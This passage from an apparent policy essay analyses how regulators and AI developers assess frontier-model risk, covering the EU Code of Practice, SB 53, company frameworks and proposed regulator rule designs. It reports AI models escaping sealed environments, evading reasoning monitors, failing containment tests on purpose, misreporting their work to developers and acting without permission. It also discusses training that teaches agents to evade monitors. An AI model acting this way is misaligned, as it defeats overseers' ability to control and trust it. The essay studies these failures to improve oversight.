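Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

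The Act doesn't specify what a risk assessment should contain. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A company that follows the Code writes scenarios for each systemic risk, then uses them for "systemic risk modelling", which calls for an account of how the harm would come about. It must also "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be a probability distribution or a qualitative score such as "moderate", though a qualitative score is hard to test against incident counts.

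Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement can be read as leaning realist, because developers must identify in advance some of what could defeat their justification. Under the Code, the main tests should also have internal validity, meaning the results are true of the test setting, and external validity, meaning they carry over to other settings.

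The Code does require one forecast that can later be checked against what happens. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and they may give a range of dates. If a company expects this in 2028 and gets there in 2027, it has misjudged how fast its models are improving. Such an error is useful to know about, but it is weak evidence about whether the company can predict harm.

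After release, developers must monitor their models and report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. The report should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is the kind of evidence a realist wants.

Incident reports must inform later risk estimates, and a serious incident or near miss can oblige the developer to update its justification. These requirements are the closest the rules come to comparing forecasts with results. But a developer can change "unlikely" to "possible" after an incident without anyone checking how wrong "unlikely" was, or whether the developer's estimates are usually too low.

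### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment.

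The law lets each company choose its method. If a company's framework promised numerical forecasts and a public score for each, California could fine the company up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise. The state has much less to enforce if the framework promises only an overall judgement. A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

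SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives mechanism claims some legal weight. For example, a developer could violate this rule by describing its test environment as sealed when it knew that agents had escaped from it. But the exception protects a developer that sincerely and reasonably believes a false explanation.

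Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The office will therefore have both risk estimates and incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to compare them. Its annual public reports, which start in 2027, will combine incidents from different companies without naming the companies, so outsiders won't be able to compare a company's estimates with its incidents.

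Catastrophes would be too rare to check companies' risk estimates against outcomes. If five companies each correctly put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, California should expect about one every 20 years. But even when no one is injured, SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. These cases are possible precursors to a catastrophe, and a developer could forecast how many it expects in a year, though SB 53 doesn't require this.

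New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The bill legislators first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Applying that ban would have required deciding how much risk was unreasonable and what evidence would show it. The final version dropped the ban, so those decisions largely remain with the companies.

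Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. These audits may reveal little if auditors confirm only that a company ran every test it promised in its framework, without checking whether the tests measure the right thing or whether last year's estimates were accurate.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 cover independent assessment of AI. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also writes that the company endorsed some of the California bills only after the recent jump in capabilities led it to reconsider them. Independent auditors would help with one weakness of OpenAI's forecasting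 trial, in which the company chose the categories and scored itself. The auditors would still need a standard to apply, and Lehane's descriptions of the two laws don't include one.

### How OpenAI turns the rules into practice

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the European and Californian requirements. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It is still developing a method for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand.

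Where feasible, OpenAI expresses these estimates as risk tiers, which describe what a model can do. For example, a model in the second of three tiers for cyberattacks gives substantial help to small organisations by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier is one input to a risk estimate. The rate of attacks also depends on how many people try and how often the safeguards stop them, as in the earlier calculation about hospitals.

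OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. It makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Much as the Code requires, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might fail.

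The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. A second-tier model can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitors that read its reasoning. Once a model can do that, a good test result no longer provides much evidence about which tier it belongs in.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added rules for training. Its guidelines of 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. In them, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

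The guidelines combine measurements with claims about mechanism. They say developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they will block further progress. Developers should also keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score its work. Otherwise training could penalise the model for writing down bad intentions, and it might learn to act on them without writing them down. This rule makes sense only if the developer cares why few incidents are detected. Under an instrumentalist reading, only the number of detected incidents matters, so training that made the reasoning look more innocent could seem like an improvement.

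### Reviews at each stage

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and outside customers get access last. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are good enough for the model's abilities and access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

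This arrangement resembles a series of small safety cases. It suits a product that keeps changing, because each review covers a particular model in a particular setting. A model's good behavior without internet access, for instance, is little evidence of how it will behave with an employee's access to the company's code.

OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models attempt to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These attackers are more capable than those most red teams could supply, which helps address the weakness that the July incident exposed. But the test works only if the models use their full abilities. A model disposed to preserve an escape route could fail on purpose, so the containment claim depends partly on a claim about the models' dispositions.

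Other claims are easier to check. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a "Control Room" system can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI can time this every week. The article also reports that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past network restrictions on 20 September.

OpenAI has also withheld a model because of test results. In September it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more willing to press on without permission or use outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI didn't need to explain why the model had become worse in these ways to justify its decision.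 Both standards allow a developer to hold a model back because of a bad result, but they differ on what a good result proves.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives safety cases a more formal role. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and the company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before general release. This version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

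The framework can be read as leaning realist, because the safety case has to show how safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For models that might undermine human control, it proposes monitoring the model's written reasoning as a first safeguard. It says this may stop being enough once a model can reason effectively in ways people can't monitor. The framework therefore identifies when the claim about how monitoring reduces risk would fail, although it will be hard to notice when a model has reached that point.

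Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" before going ahead with a model that could do all the work of one of its junior researchers. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them, using evidence about capabilities, alignment and safeguards. The policy did not require a forecast. Since Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the policy has centred on regular risk reports like the ones METR reviewed, which rate the risk in words.

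### Proposals for common standards

Companies that write their own standards have an incentive to make them easy to meet. Each also has reason to fear that its rivals' standards are looser. In autumn 2026 several of them proposed common rules. The proposals differ most in who would have to prove what.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so an unfinished evaluation would have the same practical effect as a favourable one. The institute also notes that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run system might be faster than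 building a private industry of assessors.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, though under a government agency's supervision. Meta opposes industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

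SAFA's planned work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for incident reports and accrediting auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or what a developer would have to prove. A body with test results and incident reports from several companies could find out which tests predict incidents, which is hard to tell from one company's record. The companies would have to count incidents in the same way and share results that might embarrass them.

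Anthropic has separately shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would review developers and report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that might do over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge.

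The draft bill reverses the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues proposed for safety cases, under which a system would stay off the market if the evidence were inconclusive. The bill would leave such a system on the market, and the evidence will often be inconclusive for a new kind of system with almost no track record.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed something stricter on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that how large the risks are depends on developers' choices, including how they test safeguards and how well they can look inside a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for legislation:

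- risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, with publication of serious incidents;
- tests and audits by the government or authorised outsiders, with power to stop training, use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
- independent evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors;
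- safety standards that rise with capability, and power to stop a model that doesn't meet them.

The third principle would help realists most, because evaluators with that access could see experiments and internal doubts that a company might leave out of its safety case. The fifth puts more of the burden on the developer than the draft bill does, but Amodei's list doesn't define what evidence would meet the standards. He also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules, whereas the draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

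A waiting period buys a limited amount of evidence. Suppose staff use a new model in 50,000 sessions a day and see no serious incident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate after 90 days is

3 / (90 × 50,000) = 1 in 1.5 million sessions.

Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would give a bound of about 1 in 230,000. Both bounds apply only to work like the staff's, and the model won't have been doing the research the wait is meant to delay. The wait is probably more useful as time for experiments on the model. Some critics want far more than a wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control."

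OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would make progress past each capability threshold depend on "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The burden here falls on the developer. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the actual next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

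(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity may be a useful trigger for stricter review, but it is not evidence of safety. A base model has a single perplexity on a given text, however much further training changes the behaviour of the models built on it. OpenAI, for example, hopes to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model as the abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra.

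OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main criterion for judging safety at the first threshold. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Anews traces the idea to a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold.

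Monitorability comes closest of these proposals to a claim that both standards could test. An instrumentalist can forecast what share of staged misbehaviour monitors will catch and compare the forecast with the results, while a realist can examine whether the written reasoning guides what the model does. OpenAI's proposal doesn't include a passing mark, and choosing one would also require a forecast of how often the model will attempt misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts misses 100 a year if the model makes 10,000, but only one if it makes 100.

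## How a regulator could accept either standard

A regulator can write a workable rule without settling the dispute between instrumentalists and realists. It can let developers choose which standard to meet, choose for them, or require both. Its choice would greatly affect how many unsafe systems it approves. The most promising design uses each kind of evidence to test the other. If a forecast fails, the explanation behind it may be false. A good explanation can also show where forecasts will stop working.

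### Four designs

- Free choice: the developer picks one standard and has to meet only that one.
- Assignment by harm: the regulator decides which standard applies to each type of harm.
- Both required: the developer has to meet both standards for every harm.
- Cross-checking: every mechanism claim must lead to a forecast that could fail, and a forecast counts only where the developer has reason to expect the same mechanism.

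Giving developers a free choice of standard is close to a published proposal. Buhl and colleagues would let a developer base a safety case on a direct estimate of risk, a comparison or guidelines. Lee and colleagues also list test results, comparisons, quantitative risk analyses and evidence about mechanisms side by side.

Assigning a standard according to the severity of harm builds on existing practice. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators accept only lower probabilities for more severe harms, as aviation regulators do with a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Such a grid sets how much risk is acceptable, but not what kind of evidence a developer must provide. Bank regulators are closer to assigning standards by harm, since they expect more explanation when more depends on a model.

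Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already require a version of both standards. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) describes a procedure with two "legs" for software that protects a nuclear plant. The operator must show that engineers designed, built and tested the software to a high standard, and an independent team must examine the finished product. Strength on one leg can reduce what ONR expects on the other, "but both legs need to be sound".

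These legs don't match the two standards exactly, because each can mix evidence about the design with test results. Statistical testing is the closest to a forecast. Testers run the software on thousands of situations chosen to resemble real use. If it completes about 46,000 tests without a failure, they can claim with 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. ONR considers that the strongest claim anyone can now justify for a single computer-based safety system.

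Cross-checking is also a construction, though parts of it already exist. Safety performance indicators for driverless cars attach a measurement to a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that decision-makers assess how well people understand a system. Cross-checking adds a limit on forecasts by counting a developer's record, however good, only while there is reason to think the same causes are at work.

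### How many mistakes each design makes

Suppose each standard wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, and the two make their mistakes independently. A developer with a free choice can privately try both and submit whichever works. The share of unsafe systems that gets through is then

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If the regulator requires both, it is only 0.05² = 0.25%. But requiring both also rejects

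1 − 0.9² = 19%

of safe systems, while free choice rejects 0.1² = 1%. Assignment by harm leaves the figures at 5% and 10%, since each harm faces one standard. Free choice would also accept only about 5% of unsafe systems if developers had to commit to a standard before seeing any results and couldn't guess which one would favour them.

Whether the extra protection is worth the extra refusals depends on how many of the systems are unsafe. Among 1,000 applications with 100 unsafe systems, requiring applicants to meet both standards stops about 9.5 more unsafe systems than letting them choose either one, but it also turns away 162 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if approving an unsafe system is more than 17 times as bad as refusing a safe one. It surely is when the unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, but it probably isn't when the system is a chatbot that might make up a shop's opening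 hours.

Independence is the weak assumption. A developer may take its forecasts and its evidence about mechanisms from the same staged sessions. Suppose 3% of unsafe systems recognise those sessions, behave well and pass both standards. To keep each standard's total at 5%, each must wrongly accept about 2.1% of the other unsafe systems. If those remaining mistakes are independent, requiring both accepts

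0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 3.0%,

which is 12 times the earlier figure. Suppose also that 6% of safe systems fail both standards because of one faulty grader. The table compares these cases with the extremes.

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems accepted under free choice | 9.75% | 7.0% | 5% |
| Unsafe systems accepted when both are required | 0.25% | 3.0% | 5% |
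| Safe systems rejected under free choice | 1% | 6.2% | 10% |
| Safe systems rejected when both are required | 19% | 13.8% | 10% |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, ten are no better than one. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different ways from the others. The same is true of evidence. A second standard that wrongly accepted 10% of unsafe systems, but whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce the total to 0.5%, well below the 3.0% in the table.

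Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this problem in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They analysed an idealised case with two legs, one from testing and one from a formal check of the program against its specification. The tests depend on a reliable way to tell whether each result is correct, and the check depends on a correct specification. Someone who doubts the specification will usually also doubt how testers mark the results. In one example, the check alone leaves a 12% doubt about the safety claim and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Together they leave 6.2%, rather than the 0.9% that multiplying the two figures would give. With other assumptions, two legs that each leave a 12% doubt leave 4.5% together.

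Littlewood and Wright found cases where tests without a failure should lower an assessor's confidence. In one, an assessor who starts out 99.6% confident should be only 67% confident after nearly 18,000 tests without a failure, because the results suggest that the method used to mark the tests is missing failures. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. But an AI developer's grader can also miss failures, so a surprisingly clean record is a reason to check the grader.

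In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby present a way to calculate confidence that accounts for how independent and diverse the parts of an argument are. A regulator could also make the two kinds of evidence more independent by requiring different data, graders and staff for each.

The 5% figure is unrealistic for the instrumentalist standard when harms are rare. A chatbot that fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of getting through a million conversations without a failure. If a clean record of that length is enough to pass, the instrumentalist standard wrongly accepts about 90% of such chatbots, and free choice accepts slightly more. Requiring both standards accepts about 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, hardly better than the 5% from evidence about mechanisms alone. The best reason to assign standards by harm is that the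 incident count adds a lot of protection against common failures but very little against rare ones.

Cross-checking has no simple formula, because its value depends on how often a false explanation leads to a successful forecast. Such successes are rare only if the forecast would surprise someone who held a rival explanation.

### A sample rule for the coding agent

The following rule combines assignment by harm with cross-checking. Its numbers are only illustrative.

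1. The regulator defines two kinds of incident. An incident is recoverable if the customer can undo the damage within a day, for example by restoring a deleted file. It is serious if the agent permanently destroys data, exposes a password or private information, or enters a system without permission.
2. For recoverable incidents, the developer registers a forecast every quarter and doesn't have to explain it. The actual rate must stay below 300 per 100,000 sessions and within 25% of the forecast.
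3. For serious incidents, the developer's estimate must be below 5 per 100,000 sessions. The developer must give evidence for each mechanism claim behind the estimate, including an experiment that blocks permissions at random. It must also forecast a precursor event, the number of times the agent tries to get around a block. An outside team submits the best argument that the estimate is too low.
4. The estimate and the precursor forecast cover only the version of the agent, the tools, the kinds of task and the range of blocked permissions that the developer tested.
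5. When a customer's permissions change, the developer releases the agent to that customer in stages of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 sessions. It stops if serious incidents reach 2, 6 or 31 in the respective stage.
6. The case reopens if the precursor count leaves its registered range in either direction, if a serious incident has a cause that the risk model omits, or if the developer changes how it counts without telling the regulator. The developer can't begin another stage until it has explained the miss and registered a new forecast.

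For the stricter customer, the simple form of Model B forecasts 4 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions, so the release can begin. If half of that customer's blocks occur in long tasks, the forecast rises to 6, and the developer has to change something before the release can begin.

The precursor allows an early test of the forecast. Suppose the developer's experiments show that the agent tries to get around 1 block in 100. The first stage should contain about 1,000 blocks and therefore about 10 attempts, but only 0.2 serious incidents. The developer could register a range of 3 to 19 attempts. If the forecast is right and attempts occur independently, the count will fall outside that range by chance less than 1% of the time. If attempts are really three times as common as forecast, the count will exceed the range about 98% of the time. If they are twice as common, it will do so only about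 half the time, and otherwise the error would have to be detected in the second stage.

A count that is too low also reopens the safety case. If the monitor records one attempt when the developer expected 10, the agent may have improved, or it may have found workarounds that the monitor can't detect. The developer has to find out which before it claims an improvement.

Clause 2 is less strict because the customer can undo the harm. At 200 recoverable incidents per 100,000 sessions, a million sessions would produce 2,000 incidents, and chance would rarely move that count by more than about 5%. If the count differs from the prediction by 25%, something has therefore changed, and the regulator can demand a correction without a theory of the cause.

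Clause 6 follows ONR's practice. When the independent leg finds many faults in nuclear software, the operator must fix them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks. Similarly, if the coding agent's developer misses a forecast because it misjudged long tasks, it should check every other estimate that uses the same assumption. If the developer then devises a new explanation to fit the miss, that fit doesn't count as support, and the explanation still needs a successful forecast of its own.

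The rule works poorly for harm that takes months to appear, such as a subtle security flaw in code the agent wrote, because the agent could pass every stage before anyone finds the flaw. The developer would need a separate mechanism claim about such flaws and probably a precursor, such as the number of flaws outside programmers find in a sample of the agent's work.

### What the regulator would need

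A forecast register is the least demanding requirement. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of how to measure whether language models comply with policies, the researchers wrote their predictions into their analysis code before the relevant runs, but they call them "stated predictions" because no third party could verify that nobody had altered them. Each entry in a register therefore needs a timestamp and a way for a third party to verify that it is unaltered. OpenAI's trial shows why this matters, since the forecasts its researchers scored in June were not the ones readers had seen in March.

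Each entry should record the forecast and its range, the version of the system, the conditions the forecast covers, the definition of the incident, the grader and the baseline. A developer that wants to keep a forecast secret until the results arrive could first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast's text. Once the developer released the text, anyone could recompute the code, and it would not match if the developer had changed even one digit.

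The register must keep failed forecasts. *BMMS* predicted how much of several laws its method would accept as rules about a system's output. For the EU AI Act's article on disclosure, the result was about two-thirds of the lowest figure predicted. That miss led the researchers to notice that the article regulates how companies design their systems, although it requires disclosure. A developer with 40 registered forecasts, 6 of them wrong, is also more credible than one that presents 5 successes and may have left out its other forecasts.

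Next, the regulator has to settle what counts as an incident and who reports it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system in which both developers and users report harm after release, partly because governments know much less than companies about what goes wrong. User reports are particularly useful for checking a developer's own count.

The regulator also needs access to usage data, because incident reports don't show how many sessions there were or how often the agent met a block. Sheahan and Carroll found that public chats are a poor substitute when the system is an agent. Some of the necessary legal rules exist on paper. *The Law of Stop* (2026) says the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the authorities. It also cites a proposal from The Future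 Society, a nonprofit, to give bodies a statutory right to incident data. Reporting to the developer first is a weakness when the regulator audits developers, so the regulator should receive a copy at the same time.

The most expensive requirement is people who can test claims about mechanisms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) gives an idea of the labour involved. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on that argument for three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person.

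The reviewers found a serious gap in Google DeepMind's reasoning, which assumed that an AI under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. One bad change that passes ordinary checks can be enough, and the reviewers pointed to two disasters that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

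The reviewers could not resolve other questions because the published case didn't define severe harm, describe the tools and safeguards around the model, or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend that developers give reviewers these details along with the underlying hazard analysis.

If five developers each released six models a year, reviews of this size would occupy about ten full-time people. A government could afford that, but the estimate covers only reading and analysis. To test a claim, reviewers must also be able to run the system, block its permissions at random, and switch off a safeguard to see whether incidents increase.

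### Gaming and under-reporting

Developers will pick the easier route if a rule gives them a choice, and the 9.75% figure shows the drawback of letting them. Assigning the standard by type of harm removes that choice, but a developer may then describe a serious harm as recoverable so that it has to supply only a forecast. The regulator should therefore classify harms itself, and move a harm to the stricter category if customers turn out to be unable to undo it.

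Under-reporting is harder to prevent, because a developer that misses the same share of incidents before and after release still looks well calibrated. Little research has also examined how well reporting duties work. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely examined whether particular legal duties take effect when a deployed AI system causes harm.

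An auditor can estimate the missing incidents by comparing two independent sources. Suppose the developer's monitor finds 100 incidents, customers report 60, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found two-thirds of the incidents that customers reported. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

100 × 60/40 = 150.

The two lists together contain 120 incidents, so about 30 are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both the monitor and the customers to notice, which is likely for a subtle leak. The auditor can also hide staged incidents in the logs and count how many the grader finds. Neither method works if the developer controls both lists.

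A measured rate can also become a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a developer may forecast high to avoid exceeding its forecast. Log loss discourages this. A developer that expects 2 serious incidents per 100,000 sessions but forecasts 4 will score about 6 nats worse on average over a million sessions. The limit of 5 also discourages it, because an inflated forecast may exceed the limit.

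The developer may instead train the agent until the monitor stops finding workarounds. The lower limit on the precursor count gives some protection, but only until the developer registers a lower forecast. A better defence is a second measure that the developer can't train against, such as an outside team's reading of randomly chosen sessions. If the monitor's count falls by 90% and the outside team's count stays the same, the developer has trained the agent to evade the monitor. The second measure works only while it stays out of the agent's training, so the regulator may have to replace it from time to time.

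### Would any system pass?

Developers could object that a truth requirement would block every release. The seven-part claim about detecting new cyberattacks gives this objection some support, because it needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues expected such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

The realist standard is less demanding if the regulator applies it only to claims that affect the decision. The sample rule requires only evidence about how often blocks cause serious incidents, which an experiment can provide. If a claim about the agent's dispositions is too hard to support, the developer can rely on automatic backups or a smaller release instead.

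Some systems would still fail. A regulator is right to refuse a model that could help cause a catastrophe if its developer can't show why it won't. The objection is stronger for safe systems that fail by mistake, which under the earlier assumptions are 10% of all safe systems. Their developers need a way to apply again with better evidence.

Repeated applications create a risk of their own. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

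1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The regulator should therefore record every attempt, as it does every forecast, and ask what has changed since the previous attempt. If the system has not changed, the regulator should add the new test results to the old ones rather than replace them.

### Arguing the other side

Another criticism is that safety cases invite one-sided argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay for the nonprofit Redwood Research, that drafting a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks this is worse because a company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would want the document to make it look as good as possible.

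Greenblatt would instead have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, security failures, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would comment on the report and check whether the company had removed anything important before publication. Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews already partly resemble this arrangement.

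Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, requiring them to show safety suggests stopping, whereas requiring others to show danger suggests going ahead. But he expects companies to write bad safety cases and doubts that pointing this out would lead to strong action. He would include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

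Much of this depends on who makes the decision. Greenblatt is mainly discussing what companies should disclose, and if a company will release its model anyway, a frank list of dangers is probably more useful than a polished defence. A regulator that can refuse a licence changes this, because it can reject a bad safety case. But the safety case would still be biased, and the bias may get worse when the company needs the document to win approval. A risk report could also be one-sided if the same people wrote it under the same pressure.

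Clymer and colleagues propose that a competent outside team write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read beside the safety case. The teams behind the two cases would answer each other in several rounds, some in person, as experts do at the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. Regulators might have to fund the outside team so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The idea partly follows Haddon-Cave's proposal, after the Nimrod inquiry, to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that readers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

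The review of Google DeepMind's argument is a small trial of this approach. It includes three counter-cases and a search for counterexamples, which found Knight Capital and CrowdStrike. Developers can do some of this work themselves. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a checklist item on whether developers have looked for evidence against their own claim, such as by adding at least one threat not discussed in the literature.

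A risk case can be one-sided too. A capable team can always think of another way for a system to fail, and a list of 50 possibilities doesn't show that any of them is likely. For the coding agent, the regulator could require the outside team to make the same kind of commitment as the developer. If the team believes, as in Model C, that hard tasks cause the serious incidents and blocked permissions don't, it should forecast the result of the experiment that blocks permissions at random. Model B forecasts 22 incidents in the half with extra blocks, and Model C forecasts about 2. Both forecasts go into the register before anyone runs the test.
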